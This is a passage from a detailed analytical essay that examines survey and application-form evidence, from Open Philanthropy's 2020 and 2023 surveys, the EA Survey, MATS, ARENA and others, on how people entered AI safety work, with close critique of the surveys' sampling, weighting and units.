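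Among the 34 listed influences, organisations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit, writings 20 to 30 percent, and groups and other meeting places 10 to 20 percent, depending on the measure. The question about top factors also let people name individuals they had dealt with in person. When Rose included these individuals, organisations' share fell to about 40 percent, while individuals received 30 percent, writings 15 percent, and groups and meeting places 10 percent. By this measure, some individuals had as much impact as whole organisations just by giving advice or making introductions.

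It is hard to know what a funder should do with that last result, because friendships can't easily be funded directly. A funder can, however, pay for the conferences and retreats where people make friends. The Centre for Effective Altruism received most of its points for EA Global and its smaller regional versions, EAGx. Respondents who name a friend they met at a conference credit the friend rather than the conference, so the split between people and organisations depends partly on which comes to mind first.

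The highest-scoring influences in the survey got about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring ones, and none got more than 10 percent of the total. Before the survey, the team had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts were more than 100 times as impactful as the rest, but the results looked much more even.

The method could explain part of this flatness. The scale stops at 10, so a meeting that redirected somebody's whole life can't score more than ten times as much as a blog post that slightly helped. The list also contained only things the team already expected to matter. The finding probably isn't just an artefact, because the other three measures don't use the scale and didn't show hundredfold differences either. But none of the scores adjusts for size or cost. Grantmakers need to know what a programme achieves per dollar, and two programmes with equal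 scores could differ a hundredfold on that.

Open Philanthropy classed ten of the 34 influences as associated with the rationalists, and these tended to attract more negative responses than the others, even where their overall effect was strongly positive. Still, for nearly all the influences, less than a tenth of the points came from people who said the influence had hindered them.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which anyone could take without an invitation, provides a partial check on these results. When asked what had increased their ability to do good, respondents most often chose personal contact with effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local EA groups. Apart from GiveWell, which matters less to people working on the long-run future, this is close to what Open Philanthropy found. The strong results for 80,000 Hours and the groups are therefore not simply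 due to whom the advisers knew. However, both surveys reached people who were already involved with EA.

### How much 217 people can show

Rose reported averages, charts and quotations without significance tests, because no question had more than 217 answers and simple methods were better for a team with no expert statisticians. David Moss, who works on Rethink Priorities' surveys, replied that the team had more statistical power than it thought, because each respondent had rated many things. For example, two hundred people rating ten influences each would provide 2,000 ratings.

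The advantage comes from comparing ratings given by the same person. Suppose one cheerful respondent says that everything "helped", and a grudging one says that everything "slightly helped". To find out whether 80,000 Hours did more than CFAR, you can take the difference between each respondent's two ratings, which cancels out how cheerful or grudging they are. With 34 influences and 217 respondents, there were up to 7,378 ratings, although many respondents will never have come across some of the items. Although the ratings aren't all independent evidence, the team could have used them to work out which differences between influences were too large to be luck.

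Moss treated this separately from whether the respondents were representative, which extra ratings don't address. He was fairly positive about representativeness, noting that the team seemed to have reached a large part of a small population. This is true of the population the team was aiming at, people whom Open Philanthropy and its advisers already thought promising. It doesn't make the respondents representative of AI safety workers in general.

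Weighting also loses some of the precision gained from repeated ratings. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision as a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that 207 respondents had weights of 50 and the other ten had weights of 1,000 (these numbers are invented, but distributed roughly like the real ones). The weighted sample would be about as precise as an equally weighted sample of 39 people, and those ten respondents would hold almost half of the total weight. A career change by one of them could noticeably alter the results.

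Rose also defended the small numbers by arguing that people like these are rare, and that each career may do so much good that anything which meaningfully affected even five of them is worth knowing about. That is a fair reason to read the individual stories, but a weaker reason to trust a ranking in which five people can separate third place from sixth.

### First contact, and a delay of two to four years

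Respondents first heard of EA or related ideas at a median age of 20 and a mean age of about 21. More than a quarter had heard of them by 18, and Rose reports that 9 percent had by 16.

Another person played some part in 36 percent of these first contacts, for example by recommending a book. In about a quarter of cases, a friend, partner or relative was central. No single person came up more than twice. Rethink Priorities found that personal contact was also the most common route in the open survey, at 16.3 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 12.8 percent. In Open Philanthropy's survey, people had also come in through philosophy classes, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and *Wait But Why*, a popular blog with a long post on superintelligence. Thirteen respondents had discovered two parts of the community separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, before learning that they were connected.

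On average, respondents said that 16 would have been the best age for them to hear about the ideas. Many wished they had known before choosing what to study. The team recognised that people who have built their lives around an idea tend to think they were always ready for it, but still counted the answers as a point in favour of reaching school pupils. Zabel later wrote that she expected her team to spend more time on projects for high-school students and to work more directly with undergraduates. The answers suggest that earlier contact would have suited these respondents, but they are very little evidence about the average 16-year-old, because the survey covered people who went on to do longtermist work.

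Open Philanthropy tried to choose people who had become prominent after mid-2017 so that it would learn about recent programmes. This design had a problem, because the median respondent had first heard of the ideas in 2015. The team concluded that people usually took two to four years from first hearing of the ideas to being noticed by its advisers. This estimate is rough, since the team compared the median year with its selection window and did not follow people over time. The open survey also suggests a lag, since only about a quarter of its most engaged respondents had joined after 2017.

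As a result, Rose thinks most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018. Earlier effects are missing because most people who were already prominent by 2017 weren't invited. Later ones are missing because the people affected hadn't yet had time to impress the advisers. For example, if a student joined a new AI reading group in autumn 2019 and advisers took two to four years to notice her, they would have done so between 2021 and 2023, after the survey closed. The group would have received no credit in the survey, however effective it was.

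The survey's rankings therefore show what influenced people who started several years before most of today's AI safety workforce joined. A funder in 2020 could use them to conclude that 80,000 Hours was worth supporting in 2016, but a low score for a programme founded in 2019 is hardly evidence that the programme was ineffective.

### A few universities

EA groups did best when people described their lives in their own words. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with an EA group, and they mentioned 66 different groups. Most were at universities or in cities, and a few focused on a single topic, such as AI safety. The team calculated impact points for each group and adjusted the rating in eight cases where it didn't fit the rest of the person's account.

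| Groups | Share of all groups' points, unweighted | Share of all groups' points, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Groups at four universities received about half the credit that respondents gave to EA groups of any kind. Their share was higher on the weighted count, so the people they had helped tended to be those whose careers the advisers valued most.

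These are shares of the groups' points only. "Local EA groups, including student groups" was one of 34 influences on the list, and none of them got more than 10 percent of all impact points, so the four universities had at most about 5 percent of the total. Groups did much better on the top-factor question, but the numbers for individual groups there were too small for the team to publish a breakdown.

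The four groups may have led because they were unusually good, but they were also older. Some groups at other leading universities started only in 2016 or later, so with a delay of two to four years, few of their members could have become prominent in time for the survey. Some respondents had founded or run the groups they praised, and said this was part of how the groups had affected them. Running a group probably changes people more than attending it, but a student with the drive to start an EA group at 19 might well have ended up doing this work anyway.

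Rose suggested that the unevenness might mean there was room for much more impact at universities such as Princeton and MIT. But relative to its size, MIT produced respondents at about twice the rate of Oxford or Cambridge, without a group that received nearly as much credit. Rose notes that 7 percent of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8 percent each at Oxford and Cambridge, although MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates and the other two about 12,000 each.

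That figure is based on only about 15 MIT graduates, so a few chance invitations could have produced it. It could also mean that MIT students are especially suited to technical work, and that a stronger group would have brought in even more of them. But MIT students evidently had other ways into the field. If Oxford had had no EA group, some of the people who credited it would presumably have found those ways too, yet the survey's points for the Oxford group include them.

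## The 2023 survey and how far it can be compared with 2020

Open Philanthropy ran its second survey in 2023, when students who had joined a reading group in 2019 could already have found jobs. Asya Bergal, who works on capacity building at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), published some of the results in March 2026, in a post urging more people in AI safety to do this work. The respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and people early in their careers whom the team thought promising.

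The team again chose whom to invite. In one open-ended question, it asked respondents to name the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path. Bergal gives "my partner" and "inherent curiosity" as examples of their answers. Her figures cover 329 people. A colleague has put the number of respondents at about 350, so some may have skipped this question.

| Named among the four most important influences | Share of people | Number of people |
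|---|---|---|
| Any programme or organisation the team was funding | 60% | not given |
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| SERI MATS (now MATS) | 2% | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 2% | 5 |

Each person could give up to four answers, so the percentages for the 25 main entries in Bergal's full table add up to about 130. The figures for university groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences add up to 57 percent, but the share of people who came through at least one of them could be lower. Somebody who joined a student group, went to EA Global and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours could appear in all three rows.

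### What the 60 percent measures

Sixty percent of 329 is about 197 people. The three most-named programmes were mentioned 186 times in total, so at least ten or so people must have qualified by naming something else that the team funded. The number is probably much higher, because many people will have named two of the three.

Those 197 people said that a funded programme was one of the four things that mattered most to their careers. That is a substantial result, since they could have named parents, partners or temperament instead. But the figure measures reported influence, not how many of the 197 would have gone into other work without the programmes. A respondent could truthfully name a conference that had only helped her choose between two AI safety jobs.

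The figure also depends on what the team funded. If it had funded only the conferences, the same answers would have produced a figure of 12 percent. Bergal reports that her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, compared with commitments of about $26 million in 2020. If the team repeated the survey today, more respondents would probably name something it funds, even if people were entering the field the same way as before.

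The 60 percent also does not isolate the effect of the grants. From Bergal's wording, the criterion seems to be whether the team was funding the programme at the time of the survey. If so, the figure would include someone who joined a volunteer-run university group in 2018, even if the group got its first grant in 2021.

The 60 percent is not even a rough measure of effective altruism's influence, because "funded by this team" and "part of EA" are different categories. A respondent who named only a friend from the movement and books by Peter Singer and by Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found it, would fall outside the 60 percent, though EA plainly influenced her. A machine learning engineer who had no interest in EA but named a technical training programme would fall inside it if the team funded the programme. The share of respondents who named anything connected with EA could therefore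 be well above 60 percent, and the share who named an EA programme in the strict sense could be below it.

Bergal uses the surveys to argue that capacity building has had "large and predictable effects" on people now working on AI risk. The 2023 survey gives some support to the claim that the effects are large, but it can't establish that they are predictable. Like the 2020 one, it consists mostly of success stories, so it can't show how often a programme works.

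80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide to careers in recruiting and training others, repeats the figure without some of its context. It reports that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field and that "over 60%" cited a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. Some respondents weren't yet in the field, and the guide doesn't mention that the survey took place in 2023, how the team found respondents, or that Coefficient Giving funded the projects. The word "over" may be accurate, since Bergal's figure is rounded and she commented on a draft of the guide. Readers would also want to know that 80,000 Hours was the second most-named programme in the survey and receives money from Bergal's team.

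The guide also uses the figure to support its claim that AI safety would have grown much less without active fieldbuilding. The claim may be true, but a 2023 survey can't show that it holds for later growth.

### Why a margin of error would mislead

A pollster who found that 25 percent of 329 randomly chosen people had named a university group would report a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way:

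1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 329) ≈ 0.047

The margin for the 60 percent figure would also be about 5 points. These margins cover only random sampling error, and they assume that everyone in the population had a known chance of being picked. Bergal's team had no list of everyone working on catastrophic risks to sample from. She describes the sourcing as ad hoc and says some respondents came through organisations that themselves do capacity building.

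Suppose, using invented numbers, that such organisations suggested 80 of the 329 people and that 90 percent of those 80 named a funded programme. That group would account for 72 of the 197 people who named one, leaving 125 among the other 249 respondents, or 50 percent. In this example, asking programmes to suggest names has raised the result from 50 to 60 percent, and that 10-point increase is twice the margin of error. Inviting more people in the same way would shrink the margin of error but not the increase.

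Bergal also warns that respondents may have been thinking about programmes funded by Coefficient Giving because Coefficient Giving was asking. If the prompting led one in ten of the people who would otherwise have named no funded programme to name one, the figure without it would have been about 56 percent instead of 60. The limit of four answers lowers the figure, since somebody who would have put her student group fifth doesn't count. But the sourcing and the prompting both seem likely to inflate it, and I would be surprised if the limit fully offset them.

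She writes that the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data. The figures in her post appear to be uncorrected, and she doesn't explain the corrections or say how much difference they make.

### How the grouping affects the ranking

Bergal sorted the answers by hand into categories that she calls somewhat subjective, and the choice of categories can affect which one ranks first. The top row, "University group", combines all groups at all universities, both general EA and AI safety, while each writer gets a separate row. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander have 101 mentions between them, and Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes* adds another five. If nobody named more than one of these, a single "books and blogs" row would have 106 people, or 32 percent, and would rank above university groups. If many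 people named more than one, it could rank below them. The published table doesn't show how much overlap there was, though Bergal could work it out from the individual answers, which she has.

The Centre for Effective Altruism is also split across rows, with 38 people for its conferences, 11 for its online forum and 6 for the Centre itself. Together these would account for between 38 and 55 people, or 12 to 17 percent, before counting any of the university groups the Centre supports. LessWrong, by contrast, is included in the total for Lightcone, which runs it, while Yudkowsky's writing on the site is counted under his own name.

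All of these choices are defensible. A funder deciding whether to support the Centre's conferences wants a separate row for them. But someone asking whether people or books bring more newcomers into the field would need different rows, and might get a different ranking.

### A picture of 2020 to 2022

Bergal says the 2023 survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. The 2020 survey mostly captured effects from 2015 to 2018, so the delay between influence and survey was shorter in 2023. This may be because newcomers were becoming useful faster or because the team looked harder for recent arrivals.

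The dates help to explain the low scores of the training programmes. Only six people named SERI MATS, which was new during this period but is now one of the field's main training programmes and, according to Bergal, one of her team's biggest grantees. Seven named "FTXF", presumably the defunct philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. With numbers this small, two people changing their answers would put MATS ahead. Bergal warns against treating the results as current, and says that routes into the field have changed since.

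The survey also came too early to capture much of the interest that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal for LessWrong and its sister projects, reports that many measures of the site's activity peaked in 2023, and attributes this largely to ChatGPT and two widely read pieces by Yudkowsky. The appeal also quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who would not be surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one post by Yudkowsky, which argued that humanity would probably fail to solve alignment.

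In the survey, 11 percent of respondents named any of Yudkowsky's writing. That doesn't refute Wentworth, because many respondents will have entered the field before April 2022, and others weren't working on alignment at all. He also based his claim on occasional conversations with newcomers, who may have been the sort to seek out a LessWrong author. But if he is even half right, a survey of people who entered that year would have had very different results.

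### Shares of people and shares of listings

In 2020, about 45 to 50 percent of what people listed had to do with EA or related ideas, and in 2023, 60 percent of people named a funded programme. The first figure is a share of listings and the second is a share of people, so the difference between them does not show growth.

When each person names a given influence at most once, the conversion is

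Share of listings = people who named it / (all people × answers per person)

If all 329 people gave four answers, there were 1,316 listings. University groups then have

82 / (329 × 4) = 82 / 1,316 ≈ 6 percent

of the listings, even though 25 percent of people named one. Both figures are correct. A quarter of the respondents named a university group, and about one answer in sixteen was a university group. In the same way, 80,000 Hours goes from 20 percent of people to 5 percent of listings, and the conferences go from 12 percent to 3 percent. The true shares of listings would be a little higher if some people gave fewer than four answers.

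Directly comparing the two surveys can be badly misleading, as the figures for the Centre for Effective Altruism show. In 2020, fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed the Centre, apparently including its conferences, as a top factor. If 15 did, that is 6.9 percent of the respondents but only 1.7 percent of the 867 listings. In 2023, 12 percent of respondents named the conferences. Comparing that with the 1.7 percent would suggest that the conferences' influence had grown about sevenfold. Comparing shares of respondents gives growth of about 70 percent, and some or all of that could be due to whom the team invited.

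The 60 percent is harder to convert into a share of listings, because one person might have named several funded programmes. If each of the 197 people named exactly one, funded programmes received 197 of the 1,316 listings, or 15 percent. If all four of each person's answers were funded programmes, the share was 60 percent. The true share is probably towards the lower end of that range. The groups, courses, events, websites and advice services in the table that the team could plausibly have been funding received about 280 listings, or 21 percent of the total. Funded programmes named too rarely to appear in the table would add to that.

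The 2020 figure is just as hard to convert into a share of people. Between about 45 and 100 percent of respondents could have given at least one EA-related answer, depending on how those answers were spread among them. The 60 percent from 2023 falls inside that range, so the published figures can't show whether EA's influence rose, fell or stayed the same.

Even if the units matched, the two figures would cover different things. In 2020, the team counted anything clearly related to EA, regardless of who funded it, while Bergal's 60 percent covers only the team's grantees. The questions may also have differed. The 2020 survey asked what had increased people's expected positive impact compared with their peers, whereas Bergal describes a question about their career path. A respondent might say that a demanding father made her effective at whatever she did, but not list him as a reason she works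 on AI. Bergal may have been paraphrasing, but that can't be checked without the 2023 questionnaire.

The order of the most-named influences is a better basis for comparison, because changing the unit doesn't affect it. In 2020, respondents named EA groups as a top factor far more often than anything else on the team's list of 34 influences. 80,000 Hours matched the groups only on the weighted count of free-text mentions, and the Centre was third on the unweighted count of top factors. In 2023, the order was university groups, 80,000 Hours and the Centre's conferences. The 2020 ranking rested on very few answers, so it is reassuring that groups came first again in a larger survey three years later. The agreement is weaker evidence that groups come first for the field as a whole, because the same funder chose the respondents both times.

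The lower rankings appear to have changed. CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute ranked fourth and fifth in 2020, but in 2023 only nine people named the institute, and CFAR doesn't appear in Bergal's table.

### What the team has not published

After the 2020 survey, Rose wrote a series of posts on how the team chose respondents, what it asked and how it calculated the scores. For 2023, the public evidence is a few paragraphs and one table in a post about something else. Bergal describes the surveys as in-depth and says they used a variety of questions about what had influenced people, but she reports the results of only one question. She gives no response rate. She also gives no breakdown by field, so readers can't separate AI safety researchers from biosecurity staff, or from people who run the kinds of programme the survey was evaluating. She doesn't say whether the team weighted respondents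 by the guessed value of their careers, as it did in 2020, how many people took both surveys, or which programmes count towards the 60 percent.

Most of the answers to the one reported question are missing too. The table's 25 main entries account for about 426 mentions, roughly a third of the 1,316 possible listings. The rest presumably include partners, parents, curiosity, named friends and programmes that only a few people mentioned. Bergal says she can't share individual responses, but she has published career stories that she collected separately.

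There are good reasons for some of this. Respondents answered personal questions at length, and a public ranking based on three or four answers could damage a small organisation. In 2020 the team published only the ten highest scores on each measure, partly because it feared that readers would judge the low scorers more harshly than the evidence warranted. Bergal's table goes further down the list.

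But two more numbers would make the surveys much easier to compare, and publishing them would identify nobody. One is the share of people in 2020 who named at least one programme the team was then funding. The other is the share of all listings in 2023 that had to do with EA. The team should be able to calculate both from answers it already has, though for the second it would have to classify the 2023 answers by the 2020 rules.

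The same team does not appear to have run a later survey, so neither survey covers many of the people who have joined since 2022, who are probably most of the field.

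## Other evidence on where researchers and policy staff came from

The obvious way to find out where AI safety researchers came from is to ask a random sample how they first heard that AI might be dangerous. The nonprofit Apart Research tried something similar with its survey *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, which asked people already engaged with the subject where they first encountered it, what they thought of it then, and which arguments convinced them now. It sought about 100 responses through the EA Forum, an AI safety Facebook group and similar places. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a study that combined data from several groups, was probably describing the same survey when they reported 70 respondents so far and offered to share the results privately.

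Most of the other evidence comes from surveys and application forms designed for other purposes. Respondents said how they had heard of effective altruism, a fund or a training programme, which is not the same as how they came to work on AI risk.

### AE Studio's two samples

AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the EA community (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It asked about demographics, personality, moral values and opinions about the work, but not about how people had got into the field.

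Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and most of the EA members were over 30. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the researchers and by about two to one among the EA members. Around 55 percent of the researchers called themselves at least somewhat politically progressive, compared with around 80 percent of the EA members. At first glance, these differences might suggest that alignment researchers are not simply effective altruists who took technical jobs.

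But AE Studio aimed its EA survey at people who weren't doing technical alignment work. An effective altruist who had become an alignment researcher belonged in the alignment researcher sample, so the comparison is between people who went into alignment and EA members who didn't. Student EA groups could have recruited all 125 researchers, and the results could still look the same if the young men with computer science degrees went into alignment and other members went into global health.

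AE Studio found virtually all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, with a $40 donation to charity for each eligible person. One reader who had abandoned the survey partway through suspected that the sample was mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the researchers had funding, that about 75 percent had been doing the work for over a year, and that they came from some two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This answers the concern about seniority reasonably well, but it doesn't help show where researchers came from, because an organisation is listed as soon as one employee responds, and the employees most likely to see the survey are those who read the EA Forum.

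Researchers' donations are weak evidence of where they came from. AE Studio listed the choices of 93 researchers who each had $40 to give. Of these, 37 chose AI Safety Camp and 26 chose MATS, both of which train newcomers. Many of those donors may have been alumni, or they may just have thought that training was a good use of the money.

The EA sample is more useful as a reason not to treat the whole movement as a pool of AI safety recruits. On average, these members rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, and they wrongly expected other members to put AI first. A researcher at Rethink Priorities doubted that committed members shared this ranking. In his organisation's data, AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest among the more than 500 respondents who worked for EA organisations and the 800 who worked directly on a problem. Some of the gap between the two surveys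 arose because one question was about which causes were promising and the other was about how to divide resources. Neither question measured how many respondents had taken jobs in AI safety or were likely to.

### How people join effective altruism

The EA Survey is much bigger, with roughly 1,850 respondents in 2024 (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). Every edition since 2014 has included a question about where respondents first heard of effective altruism. In 2024 the most common answers were a personal contact (17.9 percent), 80,000 Hours (15.8 percent) and a book, article or blog post (12.7 percent).

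These figures describe members of the EA movement rather than AI safety staff, but they are relevant because someone can enter AI safety through EA without community building having brought them into EA. Rethink Priorities sorted 1,196 written answers by whether outreach had played any part in the person's first contact with EA. It found active outreach, such as an advertisement, a student group or a talk by a prominent member, in 31.2 percent of cases. In another 24 percent, the person had come across something effective altruists had made, for instance while searching for career advice. The remaining 44.8 percent involved neither, and people who had heard about EA from a friend usually fell into this category.

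If AI safety researchers resemble the other respondents, about 28 of every 50 who came through EA first heard of it through outreach. That number doesn't measure what outreach achieved, because the friends who told the other 22 may have come through a student group themselves, and a conference may have turned a mild interest into a career. Still, even if half the field came from EA, it doesn't follow that EA community building recruited half the field.

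LessWrong, one of the older routes into EA, introduced 39.1 percent of respondents to the movement in the 2014 EA Survey, but its share has since fallen to single figures. Rationalist writing may still supply many AI safety researchers whom the survey misses. Someone who goes straight from LessWrong to a job in alignment, and never takes much interest in EA, has no reason to fill it in. Neither does someone who came through an EA group, found work in AI safety and then left the movement. The personal contacts that attract some people to EA also lead others to leave. In the 2020 edition, Rethink Priorities found that 13.2 percent of respondents said personal contacts had harmed their involvement, and these were people still involved enough to answer.

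The 2024 survey is most useful here for its check on how recruitment affected its results. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, had linked to the survey, and 14.6 percent of respondents arrived from there. Excluding them lowered the share who had first heard of EA through the blog from 8.4 to 4.6 percent. Another 18.5 percent arrived from 80,000 Hours, and excluding them cut its share of first contacts from 15.8 to 11.5 percent.

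The lower figures aren't necessarily right, because excluding everyone who arrived from the blog also excludes real members of the movement who read it. But the check gives a rough size for an effect that people usually have to guess at. Recruiting survey respondents through a website can raise that website's apparent importance by a third or even nearly double it. AE Studio and the training programmes found people through the same kinds of channel, so they probably have the same problem, and it may well be worse because they used fewer channels.

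Highly engaged respondents were about twice as likely as the others to say that an EA group had helped them get involved (40.5 percent compared with 19 percent), and more than twice as likely to mention personal contact with effective altruists. The top level of the engagement scale includes working at an EA-aligned organisation as an example, so members who work on AI safety probably resemble the highly engaged respondents more than the others. Groups and friends may therefore have mattered more for them than for the average respondent.

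### Applying for a grant or a course

Application forms have an advantage over community surveys because the people filling them in are trying to do the work. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that supports many independent AI safety researchers, asks applicants how they heard of it. After a brief look at about 200 applications, a member of the fund's team estimated that 50 to 60 percent had heard through the EA community (the forum, local groups, events or personal connections). Another 10 to 15 percent had heard through programmes such as MATS, and 5 to 10 percent through LessWrong or 80,000 Hours. Fewer than 5 percent had found the fund by searching online.

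This is about as close as any outside source comes to a share for EA, but it is an estimate of how people found an EA fund. A machine learning doctoral student with a sympathetic supervisor and a government scholarship wouldn't appear in it, because she wouldn't need the money. The fund also makes grants outside AI.

MATS asked people interested in its summer 2023 programme a similar question and got 381 responses. It concluded that its scholars generally come from AI safety and EA communities. This is plausible, but the responses came from an interest form, and most people who express interest in a selective programme never become scholars. The conclusion also groups AI safety and EA communities together, so it doesn't show how many scholars came through EA. Someone who heard about MATS in an AI safety group's chat might have joined that group because of a physics lecture, a blog post or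 three years in student EA.

The answers also reflect where MATS advertised. It relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety workspaces on Slack, LessWrong, the EA Forum and two job boards, one of them run by 80,000 Hours, because it wanted applicants who cared about catastrophic risk, not just experience in AI. For the summer 2023 intake, it tried to reach a wider audience through a post on Twitter and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Before applications closed, MATS reported that it had yet to see a massive influx from these sources. This is weak evidence that few people in the wider public were suitable candidates, because the outreach was so limited.

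More detail is available on the qualifications of later intakes. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants. Of those accepted, 28 percent had a doctorate or were working towards one, and another 30 percent had a master's as their highest degree or were studying for one. People with doctorates join EA groups too, so the doctoral share doesn't show how many came through academia rather than EA. MATS had also told applicants that its ideal candidate would know as much about AI safety as someone who had finished an introductory alignment course. Participants had usually become interested in the subject before they applied.

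ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety in London, describes its participants by occupation. Its January 2026 course had 29 participants, chosen mostly from about 370 applicants. They included seven software engineers, seven current or recent doctoral students, six other students, three AI safety researchers, one EA field-builder and a few others. The field-builder had been working for the EA movement, but the other participants' occupations don't show whether they were involved in it. Any of the software engineers could have been active in an EA group outside work, and ARENA had advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board and in AI safety channels to reach people who already knew something about the field.

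By contrast, ARENA reports that some participants said its course was the first place where they hadn't felt alone in their interest in AI safety. They can't have had much support from a local EA or AI safety group, though they may have read the same websites as everyone else.

Other records cover people's plans rather than their backgrounds. A survey connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online course that became part of BlueDot Impact, asked 61 people what they would do next. The great majority planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship, and only two said they would seek funding. The answers are useful for planning a course, but the survey was announced on LessWrong, so the respondents could have been any of the site's readers.

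80,000 Hours has gathered a good deal of information about people who want to work in AI safety. Its 2022 user survey covered how engaged people were with EA and how EA programmes had affected their career plans, but it provides no evidence about people who had never used 80,000 Hours. More recently, 80,000 Hours invited everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI, including those already employed in the field, to share their details with over 100 potential employers and cofounders. The invitation covered operations, governance and engineering as well as research, so the register could be a better starting point than a forum post for surveying how people entered the field. It would still over-represent people looking for a new job and people who trust 80,000 Hours with their CV.

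### Routes that need not pass through EA

The clearest sign of a large audience outside the usual groups comes from a survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. In early 2021 it asked people interested in AI safety what information or help they needed, and at least 120 answered the main question. The organiser later estimated, from when the responses arrived, that half had come from Rob Miles's audience. She also recalled that a substantial fraction had asked for help that already existed without knowing about it, though because she was relying on memory she could only put the figure between 20 and 70 percent. This is what you would expect of people who had learned about AI safety online and had nobody nearby to tell them about the courses and fellowships.

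Many people in this audience will never have taken a job in the field, so they don't represent its workforce. The estimate also shows how people found the survey, which may not be how they found the subject. For example, someone who subscribes to a YouTube channel may also belong to an EA group. Still, a survey circulated mainly among EA groups would presumably have reached a very different set of people.

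Academics probably come to AI safety by very different routes now than they did a few years ago. Around 2022, Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, and only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment, according to the combined analysis. At that time, there was a fair chance that a machine-learning student who worried about catastrophe had picked up the worry outside her department. The same analysis found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research than their seniors. Marius Hobbhahn drew a similar conclusion about younger academics from more than 100 conversations, and found that papers the academic community had already accepted were a good way to start such conversations.

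There are far more safety papers now, as the count of conference papers showed, so a doctoral student can come across the subject in her own reading. This is a reason to expect more researchers to enter the field without EA's help, but it doesn't measure how many have. Some of the papers also exist because EA funders paid for the research.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the leading AI companies treat safety research and safety implementation as separate jobs. People in implementation turn research ideas into working products, for example by making a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding. The companies fill these jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems. An engineer who moves from another product team may have joined the company with no particular view about AI risk.

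For research posts, the interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. Senior researchers have little time to supervise, so a bad hire is a serious setback. This kind of hiring tends to reproduce the existing staff's network. If an organisation's first ten researchers met through EA, the eleventh is more likely to know someone who did, even if she has never been to an EA event. Fellowships weaken this effect by giving outsiders a chance to work with established researchers, but they weaken it less if they select many of their fellows from the same network.

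A company's safety researchers and implementation staff can therefore have quite different origins. The Glass.ai estimate of 373 people at four companies probably includes many who work on implementation, while a survey that circulates on LessWrong will mostly reach the researchers. Applying the researchers' EA share to all 373 would overstate EA's share of the whole group, perhaps by a lot.

### Whether the sources agree

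| Source | Who answered | What the answers show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2024 | About 1,850 EA members | How they first heard of EA | 17.9% from a personal contact, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About 200 applications | How applicants heard of the fund | 50–60% through the EA community (rough estimate) |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 381 people interested in the programme | How they heard of MATS | Generally through AI safety and EA communities |
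| AI Safety Support, 2021 | At least 120 people interested in AI safety | How they probably found the survey | About half through Rob Miles |
| ARENA, January 2026 | 29 participants | What they did before the course | 7 software engineers, 7 doctoral students, 1 EA field-builder |
| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Demographics, personality and opinions | No measure of origins |

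The fund's 50 to 60 percent is a share of applicants based on how they found the fund, which neither of Open Philanthropy's two surveys measured. Its closeness to the surveys' headline figures therefore overstates how much the sources agree. All three figures could be accurate for their own samples but wrong for the AI safety workforce.

A more cautious reading is that EA networks account for roughly half of the people in the pools that EA funders and their grantees draw on, which would be a large contribution. That estimate is weak evidence about civil servants, engineers who changed teams, or professors who took up interpretability. If EA supplied a much smaller share of those people, its share of a broadly defined workforce could be well under half and still be consistent with the table.

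The AI Safety Support survey doesn't contradict the fund's figure either, because the two cover different groups. EA was the main source among people seeking money from an EA fund, while Miles's YouTube channel was the main source among people who answered a survey that his viewers could find. This is a good reason not to average such percentages, since the average would only reflect where people had posted links.

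Some survey errors understate EA's share of the workforce. Questions about how people heard of a programme record only the last step, so an applicant who says she heard of MATS from a job board may have known to look there only because of a student EA group. Surveys that reach only current members of the movement miss the people who left it for AI safety. Correcting for these errors would raise EA's share, but correcting for where the surveys circulated would lower it. The second correction looks larger for the workforce as a whole, mainly because so many of the missing people work in places where nobody would have seen the survey link.

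### Policy staff

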